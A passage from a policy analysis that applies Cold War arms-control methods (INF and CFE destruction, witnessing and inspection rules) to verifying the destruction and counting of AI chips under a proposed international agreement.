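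States have already reused these methods after a war. In 1996, Croatia, Yugoslavia, Bosnia and Bosnia's two entities signed an agreement modelled on the CFE Treaty and destroyed about 6,600 heavy weapons within 16 months. But foreign troops were keeping the peace in Bosnia, and none of the parties was a nuclear power.

The negotiations over Ukraine have taken a different direction. An American draft plan of November 2025 would have capped Ukraine's armed forces at 600,000 people, with no matching limit for Russia. In November 2026 the Kremlin asked NATO to return to its force posture of 1997, before the alliance expanded eastward, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 188 · Kremlin readout* (2026). That would mean withdrawing NATO forces from eastern member states, but would not require counting or destroying any Russian weapons.

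CFE methods would also need changes to suit the war in Ukraine. The treaty's five classes of weapons leave out small attack drones, which have done much to drive tanks from the battlefield. Drones are cheap, easy to hide and quick to replace, so destroying them would achieve less than destroying tanks. Limits on tanks and artillery could still slow preparations for another large offensive, provided they covered Russian as well as Ukrainian forces.

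Negotiators would have to decide how far into Russia the limits would reach. A zone near the front would let Russia keep its surplus outside it. Even the old CFE area would exclude the 349th base in Altai and the arsenal near Irkutsk. *Russia Is Stockpiling Armored Vehicles* (Axe, 2026) reports that rows of new vehicles appeared there between February and December 2026.

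## Applying the destruction and witnessing procedures to AI chips

An AI accelerator is easier than a tank to destroy permanently but harder to identify and guard. No workshop can weld a broken chip back together, so the rule for how much damage counts as destruction could be shorter for chips than for a T-55 tank. But a working chip, a burnt-out chip and a counterfeit can look the same from outside, and a thief could carry any of them away in a bag.

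*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) outlines "elimination inspections" for AI chips. Inspectors, supported by unattended surveillance equipment, would watch an agreed procedure at a declared facility. Baker describes the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, and does not recommend it as policy. He does not settle how to damage a chip or how to tell a real one from a fake. The INF and CFE procedures suggest ways to damage chips, but are less helpful for detecting fakes.

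### Breaking the die

An accelerator starts as a die, a thin piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors. The die of Nvidia's H100, a widely used model, measures about 8 square centimetres. The manufacturer places the die beside stacks of memory on an interposer, a layer of fine wiring that connects them, and encloses everything in a package. The package goes onto a circuit board with a cooler, and a typical server holds eight of these boards. Some newer models have two or more dies in each package.

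The INF Treaty required cuts to be made away from assembly joints. In a server, the equivalent joints are the connectors, the screws on the cooler and the solder under the package. A crew could saw a server in half and leave all eight packages intact, ready for new boards. Boards and coolers are easy to replace, but the dies and memory stacks inside the packages are not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging, and that only three companies make the stacked memory. An equivalent rule for chips would therefore require breaking every die and every memory stack.

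Both treaties specified the damage required and let the owner choose the tool, an approach that would suit chips well. Governments already use it when they destroy chips to protect secret data. The US National Security Agency's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014), since replaced by a newer edition, covered memory chips and a type of programmable logic chip, which users were to burn or grind into particles of about 2 millimetres. Grinding an H100 die to that size would leave roughly 200 fragments. The current US government guide is Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. According to a summary by a data-erasure company, BitRaser's *NIST 800-88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, the guide allows melting, pulverising, disintegrating, incinerating and shredding, provided that no laboratory could recover the data afterwards.

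These standards are stricter than arms control needs, because a fragment of a memory chip may still hold readable data, whereas a fragment of an accelerator cannot train a model. One crack across the whole die would almost certainly disable an accelerator permanently, since the broken wires are too fine and numerous to reconnect. Damage to one corner would be less certain to disable it, because manufacturers routinely sell accelerators with faulty sections switched off.

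A small fragment size is still useful because it is easy to check. A memory stack is about a centimetre across, so a coarse shredder could let one through whole. With a 2-millimetre screen under the blades, inspectors would only have to check the screen and look through the debris. Burning is harder to check. The NSA lets owners burn hard drives at 670°C, but silicon melts at about 1,414°C, so a die could come out of such a fire in one piece. It would probably no longer work, but an inspector could not tell by looking.

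The same objection applies to disabling chips electronically, for example with a command that burns out internal fuses. This would be quick and clean, but a disabled chip would look like a working one, and inspectors would have to trust that nobody could reverse the command.

As under the CFE Treaty, owners could keep the other parts, in this case the ordinary processors, power supplies, network equipment and coolers. This would make destruction cheaper without preserving any accelerators.

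### What the owner would have to bring

The CFE rule on complete assemblies would not be enough for chips, because an accelerator package always arrives in one piece, even if the chip inside is dead or missing.

US prosecutors alleged a deception of this kind in March 2026, when they charged three men with diverting servers with restricted AI chips to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They allege that the men filled warehouses in Southeast Asia with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the real ones, to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a US Commerce Department inspection, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. By then, prosecutors allege, the real servers had already gone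 to China. A court has not yet tested these allegations, but the method described is cheap and needs no knowledge of chip design.

A complete-assembly rule for chips would therefore have to require a working assembly. The owner would present each server with its accelerators, boards, host processors and coolers in place, so that inspectors could switch it on. Removing the data drives first would protect the owner's secrets. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) makes the same suggestion for chips sent to a neutral site for inspection, and expects some owners to prefer this to letting inspectors into their data centres.

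Some chips do fail, however. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. If that rate held everywhere, about 91,000 of the world's 20.2 million AI chips would fail each year. A state with its own chip factories would also have genuine packaged chips that had failed testing.

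If owners received full credit for destroying dead chips, they could hand in chips that had already failed and keep working ones in their place. A chip agreement could cap how many dead chips earn credit, as the CFE states did with wrecked tanks, and require owners to declare failed chips before inspectors choose which chips to test. Owners would then have to explain any dead chip that inspectors found outside the declared list.

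### Testing whether a chip is real

Inspectors under the two treaties identified weapons by type, size, weight and serial number. These checks vary greatly in how well they would work for chips:

| Check | What it would show | How an owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance and size | The model of the server or package | Build a replica |
| Weight | Whether parts are missing | Add metal |
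| Serial number on a label | Which chip the owner says it is | Move or copy the label |
| Serial number read electronically | Which chip the device reports itself to be | Install false software |
| Signature from a key inside the chip | That the right key is answering | Extract the key, or pass the question to the real chip elsewhere |
| Timed calculation | That a working accelerator is present | Use another accelerator of equal speed |

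Weighing worked for Pershing stages but would reveal little about a chip. An H100's silicon die weighs less than 2 grams, and the package and cooler around it are mostly metal, so a counterfeiter could match the total weight with a piece of copper.

Serial numbers are more useful, particularly if they are inside the chip. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn them into the silicon, where inspectors can read them electronically. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers as a first screen and then confirming a chip's identity by "attestation", in which the chip, while switched on, uses a built-in secret key to prove which chip it is. Current high-end chips can do this. Engineers have used the feature in a simple prototype that estimates an H100's location from how fast it replies.

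Attestation is weaker against a government. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, although most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could find. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists hard-to-fake chip identities as an unsolved problem. One possible solution is a "physical unclonable function", a circuit that turns tiny random manufacturing differences into a fingerprint. Another method, described in *ChipletQuake* (2025), uses a reprogrammable chip inside the package to check the neighbouring dies and the interposer by their electrical response. It needs a reference reading from a genuine part and would not help with accelerators built without a reprogrammable chip.

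For destruction, testing a chip's performance may matter more than proving its identity. Suppose an owner copies the key from one chip into another of the same speed and presents the second chip as the first. The inspectors record the wrong serial number, but the owner has still lost one accelerator of that speed. For a similar reason, INF inspectors did not need serial numbers for SS-20s. The owner gains only by presenting a chip that is slower or doesn't work, and a demanding calculation with a strict time limit would expose that.

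The test would have to run on the inspectors' own equipment, in a shielded room with no network connection. Otherwise, a dummy chip could send each question to a real accelerator in another building and return its answer. Inspectors could also measure electricity use, since an H100 can draw about 700 watts under full load. Each part of this test is ordinary engineering, but using it as a check before destruction is an inference from the treaties.

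### Watching the shredder

A shredded chip, unlike a tank that has been cut apart, leaves no serial number and nothing to measure. Inspectors would have to identify the chip before shredding and keep it in sight until it is destroyed, as they did with INF missiles.

This watch would run from the power test to the shredder. It should be as short as possible because someone could swap two chips by hand in seconds. The test benches and the shredder could stand in one closed room, with cameras over the route between them and a search of everyone leaving. Weighing the trays before shredding and the debris afterwards would reveal a missing tray, though probably not a single missing chip.

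The CFE system of opening and closing inspections would need a gentler form of damage that leaves each chip identifiable. A press could punch several holes through each die and leave the number engraved on the package readable. Inspectors could then test and record a batch, leave, and return to examine the punched chips. But while they were away, the owner could hide the tested chips and punch holes in factory rejects with forged numbers instead. This swap would be much easier than with tanks, since a van could carry hundreds of accelerators.

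Full witnessing is therefore the better model for chips. It would cost less per item than it did for tanks because a chip site could keep inspectors busy all day.

As an alternative, Baker suggests storing chips until they are obsolete and then destroying them. Inspectors would not need to guard against swaps at the shredder, but they would have to guard the warehouse for years. Russia's return of stored tanks to service shows the risk of this approach. Chips lose their value faster than tanks, but if nobody made better ones during an agreement, the old ones would remain the best available.

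### Signing the record

A joint written confirmation like the INF Treaty's would work for chips, but it would list many more items. Each entry could contain the chip's serial number, the test result, the time of shredding and a reference to the video. Both sides could sign each day's file electronically and keep a copy, so that neither could alter it later without the other noticing.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar report for American export inspections, containing photographs marked with time and place, a list of verified serial numbers, and a note of any discrepancies and the company's explanation. Only the inspecting side writes their report. If the owner signed it too, it would also record the owner's agreement to the facts, which would make them harder to dispute later.

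They also recommend that inspectors check the people they meet against a list sent in advance, and that the official record name those people. They base this on the case of the dummy servers, in which one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

The two governments would have to settle any dispute about a chip before it was shredded, because nobody could examine it afterward. Inspectors could set doubtful chips aside, as with the turretless carriers at Trencin. A chip that failed its test could go into a sealed container and remain in the owner's count until both governments agreed what it was.

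The parties would also need a shared database from the first day, because a second team would always arrive too late to see anything.

### Eighteen thousand chips a day

Destroying all 20.2 million AI chips in three years would mean destroying about 18,400 a day, including weekends:

| Programme | Items | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| INF missiles, 1988–91 | 2,692 | 2.6 |
| CFE reductions, 1992–95 | 47,424 | 39 |
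| AI chips over three years | 20.2 million | 18,400 |
| The same chips as eight-chip servers | 2.5 million | 2,300 |

The number of chips is an estimate from *AI Chip Sales*, a database by the research organisation Epoch AI. The database covers the five largest designers and counts chips delivered, without subtracting those that owners have retired. Most of its individual estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. If the total were off by that much, the daily rate could be anywhere between 12,000 and 28,000.

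The stock is also growing, and Epoch AI expects it to double roughly every nine months, according to a July 2026 New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). At that pace it would have reached about 30 million chips by December. If production continued during the programme, factories would add an average of about 74,000 chips a day in the first nine months, four times as many as the shredders removed. A programme to destroy chips would not shrink the stock without a ceiling like the CFE Treaty's or a halt in production.

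Machines would not be the main constraint. To be approved by the NSA, a machine that bends or punches hard drives must finish each drive within 30 seconds. No comparable official figure is available for accelerators, but if a press took as long per chip, seven presses running day and night could keep up worldwide. Grinding to 2 millimetres would be slower, and workers would first have to remove the heavy coolers. Even if these steps made the work ten times slower, 70 machines would be enough.

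Testing would take longer. If inspectors spent an hour on each server, they would need about 96 test benches running around the clock. If the work were spread over 12 sites, the number used for most INF eliminations, each site would need eight benches and would test about 1,500 chips a day, which a busy workshop could handle.

The number of inspectors needed depends on how carefully they check each chip. Shavit guesses that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, checking every chip in three years would take about 6,700 inspectors, 24 times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. His guess includes looking for signs of tampering and reading the chip's records, so a simple power test of a whole server should be much faster. Keeping 20 inspectors on duty at each of the 12 sites would take 240 people a day. That would allow about six minutes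 of inspector time per chip, compared with up to 0.9 inspector-days per item under the CFE Treaty.

### Finding dummies in a batch

Inspectors could save most of this labour by giving every server a quick test and examining only a random sample closely. They would choose the sample after the owner had delivered the batch, so that the owner could not prepare the sampled chips for inspection.

The size of the sample depends on the share of dummies that inspectors want to catch. The formula for sampling CFE sites leads to a simpler rule, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a study of tampering with AI model files, proves. If a share *p* of the chips are dummies, inspectors can keep the chance of missing them all to *δ* or less by testing *k* chips, where

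*k* = (1/*p*) × ln(1/*δ*)

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy, *δ* is 0.05 and ln(1/*δ*) is about 3. Inspectors would need about 300 tests if 1 percent of the chips were dummies, and about 3,000 if 0.1 percent were. These numbers apply to batches of any size, though a small batch needs slightly fewer tests.

If owners delivered chips in batches of 10,000 and inspectors tested 300 from each, the programme would involve 2,020 batches and 606,000 close tests. At Shavit's rate, those tests would occupy about 200 inspectors for three years. Testing 3,000 chips from each batch would occupy about 2,000 inspectors for the same period.

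The larger sample may not be necessary, because an owner who cheats a little in every batch has to escape detection every time. Inspectors who test 300 chips in every 10,000 examine 3 percent of everything. Their chance of finding at least one dummy then depends almost entirely on the total number of dummies, however the owner spreads them:

| Dummies in the whole programme | Chance of finding at least one |
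|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 17 | 40% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 200 | 99.8% |

An owner with a million chips could therefore expect to keep only a few dozen before being caught. Whether that is few enough depends on the agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored facilities, so hiding 17 chips could be a violation. Inspectors would have to test about 16 percent of all chips to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 17 dummies, which would take roughly 1,100 inspectors at Shavit's rate.

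These figures assume that the close test detects every dummy. If it missed half of them, inspectors would need about twice as many tests for the same assurance. Improving such a test could therefore save the work of a second team of inspectors.

### What has been tried on chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, while most of the other methods they review need years of research. A destruction programme would rely mainly on such visits, but several of its steps have so far been used only for other purposes:

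| Step | Existing practice with chips or servers | Inference from the treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Grinding memory and logic chips to protect data | A standard meant to end an accelerator's use |
| Presentation | Inspections of stored servers | A duty to bring them in working order |
| Identification | Serial-number checks and attestation | An isolated power test just before destruction |
| Witnessing | Visits by export officials and company auditors | Unbroken watch from the test to the shredder |
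| Record | Reports by the inspecting side | A list signed by two rival states |

Governments could try out the missing steps without waiting for an agreement or destroying useful chips. Data centres already remove accelerators that have failed, and two countries could practise on these, with a few working chips and fakes mixed in. The trial would measure how long a test takes and how many of the fakes inspectors catch, which are the two least certain numbers in the calculations above.

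## Applying the counting and inspection rules to AI chips

Inspectors who watch a chip being shredded know that its owner has one fewer, but not how many are left. The INF Treaty had the same gap, as the undeclared SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe showed. A state that agreed to destroy AI chips would want to know that its rival had given up all of its chips, or at least enough to matter.

### Destruction in the draft agreement

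The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The draft would let most chips survive. States would gather them into declared facilities, where inspectors would check that owners used them only for permitted work. According to the commentary, this is the only feasible option "short of physically destroying all existing stockpiles of AI chips", because today's chips are not secure enough to monitor remotely.

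The argument for destruction is that it lengthens "breakout time", the time a state would need to build a forbidden system after abandoning the agreement. A state with working chips could start at once, while one without chips or the industry that makes them might need a decade or more. Destroying the chips alone would gain much less time, because the factories could soon replace them. Scher and colleagues still prefer monitoring, because they think it can work and want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

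The draft does provide for destruction or disablement in particular cases:

| Case | Provision |
|---|---|
| Broken or surplus chips | They count as working until the owner has a destruction certificate, and nobody may sell their parts without permission |
| Broken chips in private hands | Governments may buy them cheaply to make sure that nobody repairs them |
| A member breaks the rules | The governing council may order it to give up hardware |
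| A state or company tries to build superintelligence | Members may disable or destroy its hardware, by force as a last resort, and must stop once it has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips |
| A member withdraws | It must first hand over its chip clusters and chipmaking machines, or make them permanently inoperable |

The commentary cites the INF Treaty as a precedent for letting rivals verify each other, protecting satellites from interference, and watching factory gates. It also credits the treaty with "challenge-like inspections", which overstates inspectors' access, since they could visit only listed sites. It does not cite the CFE Treaty, which is the closer model because it too let owners keep the controlled items within limits.

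### How complete the count would have to be

Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-class chips, listing the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. An appendix allows two years for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which is more realistic but conflicts with the 120-day deadline.

A state could leave chips out of a register of current holdings, just as it could leave missiles off the INF lists. To check the register, inspectors would need to know how many chips the factories had made and who had bought them. These records are probably easier to obtain for chips than they were for Soviet missiles, because most chips were sold commercially. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, which has no inspection powers, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12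 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Finding the chips is harder than identifying their owners, and Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15 percent of the chips.

Nobody can prove directly that a secret data centre does not exist. But Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that the supply of chips is finite. Each chip that inspectors find and count therefore lowers the maximum number that could be hidden. This method gives a false answer if a state is making chips in secret.

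Whether a million missing chips is too many depends on what the agreement forbids. The draft would ban training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a limit that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup>. The table combines training times from Scher and colleagues with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on what an outsider could see. The times for the higher limit are a thousand times longer:

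| Hidden H100-class chips | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | A power supply of about 100 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 3 years | Large cooling towers or chillers |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling like a hospital's |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | A 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Almost nothing |

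Under the lower limit, 1,000 hidden chips could train a forbidden model in 12 days. That is one chip in every 20,000, and a count accurate to 1 percent could miss 202,000. Under the higher limit, a cheat would need about 100,000 chips, or one in 200. Good factory and sales records might be accurate enough to reveal that many missing chips, but could hardly reveal 1,000.

Broken chips would make the count even less certain. Owners have been throwing them away for years without certificates, so a state could claim that its missing chips had been scrapped. The CFE Treaty capped accidental losses at 1.5 percent. The same percentage would let owners write off 303,000 of the world's AI chips, so a chip agreement would need a much lower cap.

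Private ownership makes AI chips harder to register than tanks were under the CFE treaty, since armies owned nearly all the tanks. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese government may not know where all of these are, so it could submit an incomplete register in good faith, and its rivals would have trouble telling this from cheating.

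### Watching the chip plants

Chips are too small to monitor by watching the factory gate, as inspectors did at Votkinsk, so inspectors would have to follow chips along the production line. Under the draft, they would start where factories make the silicon and the stacked memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips reached a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

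Such monitoring is practical because the industry is concentrated. Scher and colleagues believe only two or three plants run the TSMC process used to make most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier work on verification therefore recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, many of which train no AI. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no state could currently build a secret plant for the most advanced AI chips. A secret plant would be easier to build if simpler chips were enough to break the agreement.

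Inspectors could also check one supplier's figures against another's, because an accelerator's processor die and memory stacks often come from different companies. If a packaging plant received enough memory for 120,000 accelerators and reported making 100,000, it would have to explain the difference. Some parts fail testing, so inspectors would have to count the rejects as well.

Taiwan, where TSMC is based, probably could not sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

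Monitoring the plants would reveal nothing about chips that had already left them. Those chips would still matter even if new ones soon far outnumbered them. Scher and colleagues rightly argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, because 1,000 hidden chips can do the same work whether the rest of the world has 20 million or 200 million.

### Searching for hidden data centres

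Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus mostly on facilities already under control, but the two consider hidden facilities the hardest part of the problem.

Heavy power use makes the largest sites easier to find than tanks stored in a shed. A cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment is far larger than an ordinary building of that size would need. A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are less distinctive, because cryptocurrency mines and paper mills also draw a lot of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that an owner trying to hide a site could keep a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips secret.

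The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search anyone leaving in the meantime. An owner would struggle to remove 1,000 chips in that time because they fill 125 servers, and the cooling and power equipment would stay behind.

Inspectors would need good intelligence to use those 20 visits well. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 chips. In a country with 2,000 of them, 20 random visits would have a 1 percent chance of reaching the one that held a secret cluster. The cluster might also be in a building that nobody had labelled a data centre.

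A more serious weakness is that the draft's Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the CFE treaty, a host that refused a challenge inspection at least had to offer reasonable assurance.

Automatic triggers could remove this veto. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University, calls for a new inspection body that would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Anomalies in the data would trigger inspections, so no government would have to accuse another. This could work for large clusters, but a container with 100 chips would produce no clear anomaly, and a more sensitive trigger would send inspectors to many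 innocent businesses.

The Uppsala proposal draws on a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspected each other, whereas treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time. The CFE Treaty relied on national teams even though it had 30 members, which is why NATO and Hungarian inspectors got in each other's way at Trencin. A single inspection body would avoid that problem. The 1990 CFE Treaty also protected satellite monitoring from interference, although Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that this would be new for a multilateral treaty.

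They expect hiring to be difficult, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Counting chips and watching a shredder would require less expertise than judging whether a training run was dangerous, so a destruction programme could recruit more widely.

### Keeping computing power without hiding chips

A state might also follow the letter of an agreement and still keep its computing power. The CFE states moved weapons away, gave them to allies, converted them and argued over definitions, and chip owners could do much the same.

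#### Moving, transferring and renting

The draft is meant to cover the whole world, but a state that expected an agreement could ship chips to a country that planned not to join, just as the Soviet Union moved weapons beyond the Urals. The ban on most transfers to non-members would begin too late to stop this. Negotiators could use sales records to base each state's obligations on the chips delivered to it by a date before the talks began.

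The draft requires 14 days' notice and approval for transfers between members, and inspectors could watch the move. Chip transfers would normally be approved. Transfers of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, because the machines could supply a state with chips for years after it left the agreement. The draft sets no national ceilings, so a country that received chips would not have to destroy any others. An agreement to reduce the number of chips would need the CFE rule that made NATO countries that received equipment take on the donor's reduction liability.

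Tanks have no real equivalent to renting chips remotely. A company can train a model using chips on another continent, so a state could shred all its own chips and lose little if it could rent others. Under the draft, inspectors would monitor chips in member countries regardless of who rents them, and members could also refuse to rent to outsiders.

A state could also withdraw, as Russia did from the CFE Treaty. The draft would require a departing state to give up its chips first, which goes beyond any precedent Scher and colleagues readily found. They concede that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that left because it wanted more powerful AI would be unlikely to give up its chips willingly. Destroying chips while a state is still cooperating avoids this problem, provided the state cannot quickly make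 or buy more.

#### Conversion to permitted work

Under the draft, owners could keep chips for permitted work, mainly running existing models. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could insist on slow network links. This is more like welding ammunition racks inside the Soviet MT-LB carriers than turning a tank into a bulldozer. An owner could undo it by changing the cables, so inspectors would have to keep checking. Harack and colleagues think that states cannot yet reliably verify limits on what data centres compute, but could within five years if they made a serious effort.

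MIRI would prefer chips that cannot train models at all. It warns that a determined state might still manage to train models on today's chips that are specialised for running them. Permitted work could also become dangerous, since some models gain new abilities by doing more computation on each answer.

#### Staying just below the threshold

The draft's threshold of 16 H100-class chips exempts two standard eight-chip servers in a building, but not three. An owner might try to stay under the threshold by spreading servers over many buildings and linking them. To prevent this, the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or work together on a task. It also limits the cluster's total memory, so that a designer can't escape the rule by pairing slower processors with more memory.

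Those definitions are sensible, but inspectors would find it hard to tell whether servers in different cities were working together. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, that developers will be able to train models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Better algorithms add to the problem by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by two-thirds each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. To keep pace, the threshold would have to drop from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, a restriction that is harder to verify than a count of chips.

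The draft would also allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. A state could exploit this by relabelling a civilian data centre as military, much as the Soviet Union transferred three army divisions to coastal defence. A cap on the number of chips at such sites would limit the gain.

### Inspection as a source of secrets

To show that it is complying, a state has to reveal information that a rival may use against it. Harack and colleagues give the example of a register of chip locations, which would help inspectors but could also help an enemy plan a cyberattack. Armed forces that depend on those chips would resist handing over the register.

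*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that this problem can reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in other countries then demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can also increase that fear, because a rival could combine harmless-looking records with satellite images and power data to work out a laboratory's plans.

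Technical experts cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. Daley recalls the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required such inspections.

Daley is mainly concerned with monitoring how states use their chips. Destroying chips would reveal less than monitoring their use, especially at a neutral site. Inspectors would still learn how many chips of each type the state had given up, and could use the baseline count to work out roughly how many it had left. Harack and colleagues add that even inside a data centre, a visitor would see little more than the building's layout, the equipment and the cabling. INF inspectors worked at much more sensitive sites.

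Cryptography could protect the register. Harack and colleagues describe "commitments", short codes that a state computes from private data and can publish without revealing the data. A state could publish a commitment to its full list of chips and then reveal only the entries that inspectors chose to check. It could not alter the list afterwards without being detected, because the code would no longer match. Daley wants states to test in advance how much information such methods leak, and to give the inspected side proof of what inspectors collected and kept. He expects this to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

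### A party that intends to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement intending to break it. They say American law would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members did not. They compare this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's in nuclear arms control.

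The SS-23s and the 9M729 give this warning some support. But the draft assumes the two governments will distrust each other, and it does not rely on Chinese courts. It gives both governments all the inspection data while they continue their own intelligence work. To hide 100,000 chips, China would have to falsify sales records, conceal a huge power supply and keep many employees quiet. Hiding 1,000 would be much easier. The objection is therefore strongest against an agreement that fails if inspectors miss even a small cluster.

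Dodge and Hochberg also argue, in a section they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, that arms control is suited to counting weapons and not to a general-purpose technology. One AI model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and an inspector counting equipment would see no difference. This is a good argument against relying on converting chips to permitted work, but it does not apply to destroying them, because a shredded chip cannot run any model. Dodge and Hochberg say computing power is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they also name chipmaking machines and advanced packaging as points where one state can hold back another. Inspectors could count chips at those points.

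Their remaining objection is that slowing everyone down would help China catch up, since they think it is behind in advanced models and hardware. Equal ceilings would also require larger cuts from the side with more chips, as the CFE ceilings did from the Eastern group. Epoch AI attributes less than 6 percent of the world's AI chips to China, so American companies would probably have to destroy far more than Chinese ones. Better inspections would not change that imbalance. Daley likewise expects a country to resist monitoring if it believes a lead in AI would be large and lasting. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their agreement, but argue that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous for every country, including the winner.
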